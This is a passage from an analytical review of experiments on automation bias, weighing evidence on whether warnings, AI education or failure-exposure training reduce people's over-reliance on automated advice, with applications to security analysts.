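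The experiment was small enough for chance to matter. With 32 crews in each group, the averages and spreads that Skitka gives imply that the lesson led to roughly 0.4 to 2.1 fewer errors than the standard instruction, with 95 per cent confidence. Skitka reports that the lesson also did better than the plain order to check, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the same calculation gives a range from 0.2 more errors to 1.7 fewer. The data also cannot establish her conclusion that the order to check had no impact. Compared with the standard instruction, it could have led to anything from 0.4 more errors to 1.5 fewer.

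Errors of omission are better evidence that warnings leave the bias largely intact. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and 51 per cent missed at least one. Skitka found no significant difference between the three instructions. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 2000, they likewise reported fewer errors of commission after the lesson but no fewer errors of omission. According to an abstract that covers this experiment and a parallel one with pilots, the lesson reduced errors of omission instead, but that doesn't match the figures in Skitka's report to NASA. Here too the result leaves room for a modest benefit, because an experiment of this size had only about an even chance of detecting a fall of 0.9 errors, roughly half the average.

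The attention theory plausibly explains the split. A false directive appears on the screen at a particular moment, and a student who remembers the lesson can respond by glancing at the gauge. A missed event provides no such cue, so the student has to keep scanning the gauges and map throughout the flight while also steering. This takes continuous attention and mostly reveals nothing. Similarly, a lesson might make a security analyst open the log behind a doubtful "harmless" label without helping her find attacks that never produced an alert.

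However, a cue alone did not reduce errors. The half of the crews who saw the word "Verify" next to every directive made as many errors as the rest. The word appeared next to true and false directives alike, so it gave crews no help in deciding which ones to doubt. Security products often carry a standing notice that AI output may contain mistakes, and this notice has the same defect.

Adding a second person didn't help either. Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, although both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring. The second student also had to work through a stack of multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, and so couldn't give the monitoring full attention. Skitka had considered beforehand that working with others might make people less attentive, and cites an experiment in which people working in threes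 made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

The researchers ran the parallel study with professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots showed automation bias too, and across the two studies it persisted despite the display prompts and explicit training to verify. This study can't show whether two pilots do better than one, because all the pilots flew in pairs. The best predictors of a crew's performance were its results on a control flight and the importance of the event. That fits the idea that people ration attention, giving more to events that seem to matter.

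Some of the pilots' mistakes would be hard for any instruction to prevent. After a false engine-fire alert in the simulator, crews remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. Mosier and Skitka had seen this "phantom memory" in earlier work with pilots flying alone. A rule to verify depends on people knowing whether they have verified. An analyst who accepts a tool's verdict and then falsely remembers that the log confirmed it will believe she followed the rule, and asking her afterwards won't reveal the mistake.

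### Physicians with AI training

The lesson in Skitka's experiment took minutes, so its limited effect might only show that people need more teaching. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

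Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources, and were free to ignore the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be ones a trained doctor could identify.

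Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval: −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval: −26.6 to −10.0) |

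The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the bad advice. If the errors did not affect them, the loss among those who consulted ChatGPT would be nearer 40 points on the affected cases. These estimates are rough and depend on both assumptions, but they suggest that the headline result understates how badly a wrong recommendation can mislead a physician who reads it.

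In another respect, the headline result may overstate automation bias. The comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap comes from the other group not having that help. In Bono's figures, for example, the harm from a wrong clearance is 34 points measured against correct verdicts but 29 against analysts without AI. A third group of physicians without a chatbot would have let Qazi and colleagues separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

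Even so, the study challenges the view that education solves the problem. The physicians had received 20 hours of teaching on language models and had studied how to evaluate AI output critically. They had time, other sources and permission to disregard the chatbot, but they still did markedly worse when it was wrong. Few employers will give every analyst 20 hours of such teaching.

The physicians' situation differed from a security analyst's in ways that could make the bias weaker or stronger. They had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, whereas analysts in Bono's trial spent about two minutes on an email, and more time should make checking easier. But the physicians were judging written cases in which the chatbot's reasoning could sound as authoritative as the case itself, while an analyst can often look up a login record that shows whether the AI is right.

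### The hiring experiment

A warning did change behaviour in a hiring experiment, which complicates the view that warnings leave the bias largely intact. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They gave one group general information about the system, told another that the system could make errors, and told a third that its members were responsible for the decision.

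Participants who learned about possible errors checked the system's recommendations more intensively than those who received general information, and rated their own decisions more highly. Reminding participants of their responsibility did not have these effects, which surprised the researchers. This result also gives organisations reason to doubt that an analyst will check more carefully because her name is on the ticket.

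Kupfer and colleagues based the experiment on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people examine a message carefully when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as how credible the source seems. The attention theory differs from this one mainly in whether people lack motivation or ability. A warning supplies motivation, which helps people who could check but see no reason to, but not people who are already willing to check and have too much to do. Both situations must exist, and a recruiter looking through applications in an experiment is closer to the first than an analyst near the end of a night shift.

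More checking also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants, and Kupfer and colleagues conclude that how intensely people check influences how well they decide. But this is a correlation, and careful or capable people might both check more and choose better, so it doesn't show that the warning led to better choices. The participants' higher opinion of their own decisions doesn't show this either, and it could be a drawback if a warning makes people feel that they have dealt with the risk.

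Defenders of the attention theory can also reply that the loop takes time to develop. A participant who has just read about system errors hasn't yet seen hundreds of correct recommendations, so a short experiment measures the warning's effect when it is strongest. This reply is reasonable but untested. Skitka's flights and Qazi's cases also took place within a single session, and showing that a warning's effect fades would require following people for weeks while they used the same tool.

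### Surviving training is different from being unaffected by it

The physicians in Qazi's trial did worse with bad advice despite their course, but the trial can't show that the course failed. All 44 physicians had taken it, so there is no way to know how untrained physicians would have done. The physician newsletter AI-Rx nevertheless concluded that the course didn't work: "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." The trial didn't measure anything about the brain. AI-Rx also attributes the 14-point loss to "AI exposure", but both groups could consult the AI and differed only in the errors in its advice.

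The missing quantity is easy to state. The effect of training on the bias is the loss that bad advice causes in untrained people minus the loss that it causes in trained people:

training effect = L(untrained) − L(trained)

The trial estimates that trained physicians lost 14 points but doesn't estimate the loss without training, so its result is equally compatible with the course having no effect, helping, or doing harm. If untrained physicians would also have lost 14 points, the course had no effect on the loss. If they would have lost 28, it halved the loss. If they would have lost only 10, it increased the loss, perhaps because physicians who had learned to write prompts felt more at ease with the chatbot's answers.

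The same question separates the studies that bear on warnings and education from those that only seem to.

| Study | People tested | What they learned about AI or automation error | Comparison group that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, second experiment | Students | People over-rely on aids in two specific ways | Yes, but the experimenters had told everyone that the monitor could fail |
| Qazi and colleagues | Physicians | A 20-hour AI course | No |
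| *Check the box!* | People choosing job applicants | The system can make errors | Yes |
| Bono | Security analysts | The agent's accuracy rates | No |

Skitka's experiment therefore tested whether a lesson adds anything to a warning. It can't show whether the warning was better than no warning, because every group was warned. The same is true of Bono's trial. Of these four studies, only the hiring experiment compared people who had been told that the system could fail with people who had not, and there the warning increased checking. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute have also run experiments that varied the warning itself, and supporters of warnings rely on these.

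Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had published evidence ten years earlier that instruction can reduce it. The conclusion fits that evidence if "cannot prevent" means that some bias always remains, but not if it means that instruction is useless. People who cite the conclusion as a reason to abandon training have usually read it the second way.

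Newer studies of AI-trained clinicians do not fill the gap. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, recruited 72 physicians, all with AI training, for a trial of prompts meant to make them think again. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot. Because the lecture was part of the exercise, this study, like the first, is better suited to showing how trained participants use AI than what the training changed.

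Adding an untrained group to the 2025 trial would have helped, but probably not enough to show whether the course worked. The trained group's estimated loss of 14 points has a margin of error of almost 6 points in each direction. With another 44 physicians who had not taken the course, and the same spread of scores, the margin on the difference between the two groups' losses would be about 8 points. The trial would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit only if the course had reduced the loss by about 12 points, nearly as much as the trained group's entire loss.

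## The case that warnings and education reduce it

Supporters of warnings and education argue that people divide their scarce attention according to what they expect, so an analyst who expects one label in five to be wrong has more reason to check the log than one who has heard only that the tool works well. The best evidence for warnings comes from experiments in which people were randomly assigned to receive one. The evidence for education is weaker because it comes from comparisons of people who already differed in many ways, but it includes a direct test of future army officers.

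### Warnings in a tissue-sorting task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students and other members of the public to imagine they were doctors looking for an invented disease. Participants judged whether each tissue sample on the screen had more dark or light cells. Mostly dark cells indicated the disease for half the participants, and mostly light cells indicated it for the rest.

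After some practice, participants classified 60 samples, each with a "positive" or "negative" label that supposedly came from an AI system. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 mix of cells. The researchers kept these ten out of the first ten samples so that participants would not lose confidence in the AI at the start. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, including five of the kind it had mislabelled.

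Participants had everything they needed to catch the errors. The cells and the label appeared together, and people who worked without the AI misclassified only 4 per cent of the samples that it would have mislabelled. Because participants didn't have to search for contrary evidence, the task is a good test of whether a warning changes how they weigh evidence against advice, but not of whether a warning makes a busy analyst open another system to find the evidence.

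The table shows how often each group misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
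| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | A general warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | A general warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | A general warning, but no AI labels | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong made less than half as many errors as students who read nothing about accuracy. The difference was statistically clear only in the second half of the AI phase. This timing supports the case for warnings, because the uninformed students followed more wrong labels as the session went on, while the informed students stayed about as cautious as they had been at the start. The attention theory predicts that people check less over time, and a one-sentence warning seems to have held back that decline, at least for a few minutes.

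Vicente and Matute also conclude that stating an AI's error rate protects people better than stating its accuracy, but their data don't establish this. Given the averages and spreads for the two groups, the effect of reading "20% wrong" instead of the accuracy figure could be anything from 5 percentage points more errors to 19 points fewer. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people were less likely to accept an AI's advice when given either figure than when given none. Bono could have told his analysts that 5 per cent of the "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, rather than that 95 per cent were correct, but there is little reason to expect this would have prevented many of the missed attacks.

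Afterwards, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, which was closer to the true 17 per cent than either informed group's estimate. Yet they followed more of its wrong labels than anyone else. The warning therefore can't have helped by giving people a more accurate figure. It may have made them compare the label with the cells from the beginning, before they had settled into a habit.

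The second experiment replaced the percentage with a general statement. All participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The warned group made fewer errors, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Because the unwarned group read only the favourable statement, the experiment measured the effect of adding a warning to an endorsement. Many analysts are in a similar position when they first hear about a tool from its vendor.

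The AI's errors were false alarms for some participants and missed cases of the disease for others. Missed cases are the closer parallel to an attack that a triage tool labels harmless. The warning appeared to help less with these, cutting errors from 24 to 19 per cent, compared with 35 to 15 per cent for false alarms. But this difference could easily be due to chance, and the third experiment didn't find it either.

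### The replication

The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning and added a group that never saw the AI's labels. With the AI on, warned participants misclassified 32 per cent of the wrongly labelled samples and unwarned participants 35 per cent. Unaided participants misclassified 4 per cent, so the advice caused 28 percentage points of error in the warned group and 31 in the unwarned group. Vicente and Matute accept that the warning had a limited effect while the AI was on, and suggest that people may need something more extensive or more noticeable.

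This result weakens the case for general warnings but doesn't overturn it. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could be between 9 points more errors and 15 points fewer, a range that includes the reduction of about 12 points in the second experiment. The two experiments combined, with more weight on the more precise one, show a reduction of about 9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 16. An average warned participant would then follow roughly 23 per cent of the wrong labels instead of 32 per cent. That reduction is large enough to justify adding two lines of text, but far too small for an organisation that relies on a person to catch the AI's errors.

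It isn't clear why the two experiments differed. The unwarned groups did about equally badly in both, but the warned group's error rate rose from 17 per cent in the second experiment to 32 per cent in the third. Besides the extra group, the main change was a notice showing participants whether the AI was on. There is no obvious reason why this would make a warning less effective, so chance may have exaggerated the warning's effect in the second experiment, hidden it in the third, or both.

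After the AI was turned off, warned participants in the third experiment misclassified 15 per cent of these samples, compared with 24 per cent for unwarned participants and 6 per cent for unaided participants, who had never seen the labels. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning helped people recover, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unaided group. This inference is unsafe because a middle group can be statistically indistinguishable from both of the others, and Vicente and Matute found no significant difference when they compared the warned and unwarned groups directly.

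However, the second experiment showed a similar gap after the AI was off, and together the two experiments suggest that the warning reduced these later errors by about 12 points (95 per cent interval: 5 to 18). There is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that a warning limits what people learn from a faulty AI than that it protects them while they are using it.

Errors that analysts make after the AI is off matter to a security team, although they are not automation bias because there is no output to accept. Suppose a triage tool always labels uploads to a certain file-sharing service as harmless. An analyst who has worked with it for a year may dismiss such uploads even when the tool is offline, and may teach new colleagues to do the same. The warnings didn't clearly prevent every kind of carry-over. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned participants were about equally likely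 to follow the AI's old pattern when they later saw samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

Participants also differed widely around these averages. If everyone in the third experiment's warned group had the same 32 per cent chance of following each wrong label, the standard deviation of their error rates would have been about 15 percentage points. It was 38, so some participants followed most of the wrong labels while others followed few or none. A manager who knows only the average effect of warnings can't tell which analysts remain at risk.

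The online participants had little reason to be careful. They earned about £1.30 for sorting 97 samples, including practice, in 13 or 14 minutes, or less than nine seconds per sample. A security analyst has more at stake and might take a warning more seriously, but will also use the tool for months after reading it. Vicente and Matute cite an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people followed incorrect advice despite a warning about the AI's limitations, and say they can't be certain why a warning works in one task and fails in another.

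None of the study's warnings mentioned that the AI's errors were all of one kind. A warning to look twice when the colours were nearly balanced would have shown participants where to focus, and anyone could have followed it. A course on a particular triage tool could give analysts similar advice if someone has tracked the tool's errors.

### Does a little knowledge make it worse?

Education might also backfire. Horowitz and Kahn propose in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that reliance on AI first rises and then falls as people learn about it. In their theory, people who know nothing about AI distrust it. Those who know a little trust it too much, because they can't yet see what they don't know and so overestimate their understanding (the Dunning–Kruger effect). People who know a lot are aware of its strengths and limits, and rely on it about as much as they should.

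They tested the theory on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

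In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right. They also described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or still being tested.

Horowitz and Kahn scored participants' knowledge of AI from 0 to 1, using a short quiz and questions about whether they had heard about AI, used it or written computer programs. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the scale changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. That rate rose to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale.

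The curve fits the theory less well than these figures suggest. It includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so a high point may reflect either good use of the AI or automation bias. The fall at the top is also partly an extrapolation. The model's coefficients give 16 per cent for a score of 1, but the highest score in the survey's summary statistics was 0.86, for which they give about 19 per cent. The best-informed people in the survey therefore changed their answers about as often as the least informed.

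The model's coefficients put peak reliance at an AI knowledge score of about 0.42, but roughly three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31. This means that in the model, more knowledge of AI goes with more reliance on it for most adults. The unadjusted averages peak much earlier, near the average score of 0.22, so the turning point is uncertain. If it is as high as the model implies, a half-day introduction to AI could leave many employees more reliant than before.

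That prediction assumes that people who learn about AI come to behave like those who already know about it. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed different people at one time rather than following the same people through a course. A course that deals with over-trust directly might help people skip the overconfident stage.

An analysis in their appendix gives education better support. It covers only the answers that participants changed after AI advice and measures how many of those changes were improvements. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share was about half for those with the least AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, about half of the changes would also be improvements for someone who guessed at first and then followed the AI blindly. The better-informed participants seem to have told good advice from bad,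 though the result comes from only part of the sample and still compares people who differ in other ways.

### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 young members of the public from the earlier survey. The cadets knew more about AI, averaging 0.41 on a revised version of the scale, against 0.25 for the public.

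The lower pair of error rates covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Excluding the rounds in which the AI was right, about half of the total, raises the error rates to about 7.8 and 18.0 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues obtained almost the same figures, 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after also adjusting for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. The higher pair is the relevant one for an organisation that wants to know how often a wrong recommendation will mislead its staff.

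Even the higher pair of figures may understate the problem. Wrong advice could change only right first answers, because participants who started with the wrong answer already agreed with it. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77 per cent of answers right and the public 52 per cent. If first answers in the real rounds were as accurate, then among those who had been right, wrong advice would have changed the minds of about 10 per cent of cadets and 35 per cent of the public. These last two figures are only illustrative, because time pressure and hidden features probably made the real rounds harder than practice.

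The difference between the cadets' and the public's error rates is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public). But the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, which is too few to show what kind of cadet makes them.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still undergoing testing, while the young members of the public responded about equally to both. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random, and "still undergoing testing" is in effect a warning. The difference between the groups suggests that people may need some education before a warning means much to them.

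This is limited evidence about automation bias, because the count includes changes made in response to correct advice. Caution about an untested adviser would have made cadets reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones. It couldn't have improved their accuracy in this experiment, because both kinds of adviser were right equally often. The same caution would be sensible in real work, where a well-tested system is usually more accurate.

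### Was it education?

After controlling for whether someone was a cadet, Kahn and colleagues found almost no relationship between following wrong advice and either AI background or attitudes to AI. If the cadets had resisted wrong advice because they knew more about AI, people who knew more about AI within each group should have resisted it too. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' greater knowledge as support for their hypothesis that military education reduces the bias, but this result counts against AI knowledge as the explanation.

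If, as the earlier theory holds, over-reliance rises with a little knowledge and falls with more, a linear model could miss the effect because the rise and fall would cancel out. Kahn and colleagues didn't fit a curve to the combined data. Their scale also measures general familiarity with AI, such as whether someone has used a translation app, so it may not capture what West Point teaches about when to rely on a system.

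The advantage may instead come from the rest of the cadets' military training. If so, the result is encouraging for armies but of limited use to a company that runs a security operations centre, which can send its analysts on an AI course but can't give them military training.

The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. The practice rounds had two possible answers and no time limit, so the public's score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has no evidence of her own, so it's reasonable for her to follow the AI's advice. If the advice is wrong, her mistake would be counted as automation bias even though she hadn't ignored any evidence of her own.

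Kahn and colleagues can reply that they adjusted for practice scores and still found a large gap. This is a fair but incomplete answer, because five rounds measure skill only roughly. Someone who guesses in every round has a 50% chance of getting at least three right, so the adjustment can't fully separate guessers from people who understand the task.

The larger survey allows a rough estimate of how much skill matters. Participants who got no practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice a little over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. On average, cadets got one and a quarter more practice rounds right than the public. If switching falls by the same amount with each extra correct round, this would account for about 2 of the 10 percentage points between the two groups. Skill probably explains some of the gap, but it would explain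 most of it only if the practice rounds measured skill very badly.

Effort could matter too. The cadets' course director invited them to take part for a small amount of course credit, and 45 per cent completed the survey. These volunteers may one day have to make such identifications or act on them, so they had more reason to study the wing tips than members of an online panel did.

Another difficulty is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after many people had become familiar with large language models. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training.

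The first reason is convincing about the aircraft, but it doesn't address how people respond to AI advice, which may well have changed. The second is a guess, and the researchers themselves attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. The third assumes what the experiment set out to test. Giving the task to a new sample of young Americans would largely settle the matter. It would also remove the difference in nationality between the cadets and the public sample, which came from nine countries.

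West Point cadets choose to apply and the academy selects them, so the same qualities that got them in might make them resist bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the difference, and they leave the mechanism to later research, but their conclusion is still optimistic about education. Testing cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate, alongside students at other universities, would show whether the academy creates the advantage or selects students who already have it.

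The study still challenges the more pessimistic claim that over-trust is much the same in everyone. A group of people with a military education resisted wrong advice far better than others of their age, although they rejected correct advice about as often. This result doesn't contradict the trial of AI-trained physicians, which had no untrained group for comparison.

### Training that reduced other biases

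Supporters of education can also point to evidence that short training has reduced other kinds of bias in security staff. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of people who assess threats such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government. The study took place at a conference and reached more than half of the country's national risk analysts. The full results cover 56 analysts and 116 master's students in related subjects.

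Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give too much weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. Suppose an analyst suspects that a particular group carried out a series of attacks. She could look for more attacks that match the group's methods, or for an attack the group could not have carried out. The second search is more likely to expose a mistake, and the questionnaire tested whether people chose evidence that could prove them wrong.

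The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases in decision-making and then worked through a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before the training, analysts showed less confirmation bias than students, even on questions unrelated to national risk. The training reduced bias in both groups by about the same amount.

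The evidence that the training caused the improvement is good but not conclusive. Heerma van Voss and colleagues used two versions of the questionnaire and gave half of the participants each version first, so an easier second test can't explain the result. But every participant received the training, so some of the improvement could come from having just answered similar questions. Participants took the second test immediately after the training, so the study didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. The researchers cite earlier work in which such training improved decisions outside the classroom.

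Training also appears to reduce overconfidence, as it did in a study of about 2,000 national security officials that the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman published in 2025. An official is overconfident if, for example, the judgments she calls 90 per cent certain are right only 70 per cent of the time.

### Why automation bias may be harder to train away

Overconfidence has a remedy that automation bias lacks. The official in the example can improve by saying "70 per cent" whenever she feels 90 per cent sure, without knowing which of her judgments are wrong or gathering new evidence.

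No such general adjustment works for an analyst with an accurate AI tool. Suppose that the tool labels alerts "malicious" or "harmless" and is right 95 per cent of the time. An analyst who accepts every label will also be right 95 per cent of the time. If she becomes more sceptical and reverses one label in ten at random, her accuracy falls:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

Training can make an analyst less trusting of the AI's labels in an afternoon, but she does better only if most of the labels she reverses are wrong. To find those, she still has to look at the evidence.

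Confirmation bias is a closer comparison to automation bias, because overcoming either means looking at the right evidence. But people answering the questionnaire could see the choices and had up to 30 minutes to consider them, soon after a lecture on the mistake it tested for. An analyst who reads a plausible "harmless" label gets no such prompt. People doing the aircraft task had at most ten seconds, and in a real operations centre the contrary evidence may be in another system.

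Time and effort can't be the whole explanation, though. In the tissue-sorting task, the evidence was on the same screen as the label, and people could judge it almost perfectly by themselves. Yet in the third experiment they followed about a third of the wrong labels, even after a warning. Having the evidence in front of them doesn't seem to be enough to correct the AI's influence. They may assume that the AI has detected something they can't see, or they may prefer a mistake they can blame on it.

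The difference between the biases may also be smaller than it looks. After training, the risk analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average. Heerma van Voss and colleagues reasonably call the training a success because the bias fell. By that standard, Skitka's lesson about over-reliance also succeeded, at least for errors of commission.

The risk analysts' opinions of themselves are a reason not to judge training by how aware people feel afterwards. Both analysts and students thought they were less biased than the average person, but those who thought so most strongly were just as biased as the rest. People who became more modest after the training did not show a larger drop in confirmation bias. An analyst who says she knows all about automation bias may be right, but her saying so is not evidence that she will open the log.

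Training against confirmation bias might also reduce automation bias directly. When a tool labels an alert "harmless", the label becomes a belief the analyst can test. If she looks only for signs of a routine software update, she will probably find some. She could instead ask what she would find in the log if the label were wrong, and look for that first. This question is easy to teach and applies to any tool. However, neither the risk analysts nor the officials in Friedman's study were judging AI output.

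## The case for changing the task rather than the analyst's beliefs

For a warning to prevent an error, an analyst has to believe it, remember it on a busy shift, suspect the right alert, open the log and notice what is wrong. Supporters of redesigning the work argue that some analysts will fail at each step, and that redesign can make most of the steps unnecessary. If a ticketing system won't close an alert until the analyst enters the country of the last login, she will look it up even if she thinks the AI tool never makes mistakes.

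They would therefore change what analysts practise, whether they see the evidence or the AI's verdict first, what their managers count, and which verdicts take effect without anyone acting. Researchers have tested some of these changes much better than others, and they have mostly tested them on students and members of the public. Several of the tests also show how people can come to complete a check without thinking.

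### Training with real failures

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the main experiments on failure exposure, using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something goes wrong, an automated aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. The operator also has two smaller tasks to keep up with. As in alert triage, operators see the evidence against a wrong verdict only if they look for it.

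In an early experiment with 24 participants, some trainees saw the aid give false diagnoses during practice, while others only heard that it could fail. Those who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. Only about a fifth of the participants, or roughly five people, later made an error of commission by accepting a false diagnosis, which is too few to show whether the training prevented such errors. The people who made the error tended to have checked the least.

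In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied training with a different kind of failure, in which the aid misses faults. They warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of practice, half the students used an aid that detected all ten faults. The other half used an aid that missed two of the ten, and the experimenters told them which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally gave one false diagnosis.

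| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The difference in the second row is unlikely to be due to chance, although the percentages represent only about 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned had caught up. They had by then experienced a failure themselves, and they seem to have learned from it what the other group had learned during practice.

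The last row shows the limits of the method. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the gauges more often when the aid was silent, but they were no more likely to question its diagnoses. On average, both groups checked only 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The early experiment had found the reverse. Experiencing false diagnoses made people check diagnoses but not the quiet periods in between. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that people rely on. Security analysts would therefore need to practise both with attacks that the tool labels "harmless" and with attacks that never produce an alert.

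A larger experiment gives better evidence on errors of commission. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students who had passed a test after about four hours of learning to diagnose faults by hand. The experimenters told all the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and to always cross-check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was false. The others saw only correct diagnoses until the end, when the aid gave everyone a false one.

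Two of the 44 students who had encountered the early failure accepted the final false diagnosis (5 per cent), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20 per cent). Every student had received the same warning, so the difference is an estimate of what one real failure adds to a warning. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 29 percentage points.

The early failure had a lasting effect on checking. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had experienced the failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the rest. The gap did not close during the session, although the first group's stated trust in the aid partly recovered. This supports the view that behaviour can change without a lasting change in belief.

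Students made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses in a row than after five. This fits the attention account poorly, because gradually declining vigilance should lead to more errors after the longer run. But the students made only 11 errors altogether, and two hours is short compared with months of using a triage tool.

The Berlin training took the same time as ordinary practice. The extra work for a security operations centre would be going back through old tickets, establishing which verdicts were wrong and turning them into exercises. In the simulator, the alarm light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon learned of their mistake. An analyst who closes an alert about a real attack gets no such signal, so an instructor has to point out the error.

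The exercises can also go out of date. If an update fixes the errors in the practice queue and introduces new ones, the training will teach analysts to look in the wrong places. In their report comparing Patriot with Aegis, Kahn and colleagues describe a case in which users did not know about a change. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the nose down, and did not explain it well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

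### One false alarm in a simulated nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis tested failure exposure on a task closer to military warning. Its 113 participants, most of whom had no relevant expertise, worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system.

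After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially threatening, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| What participants had seen in the first four crises | Launched a strike in the fifth |
|---|---|
| AI assessments that were reliable throughout | 31.4% |
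| AI assessments that included one false alarm | 9.1% |
| No AI assessments | 8.8% |

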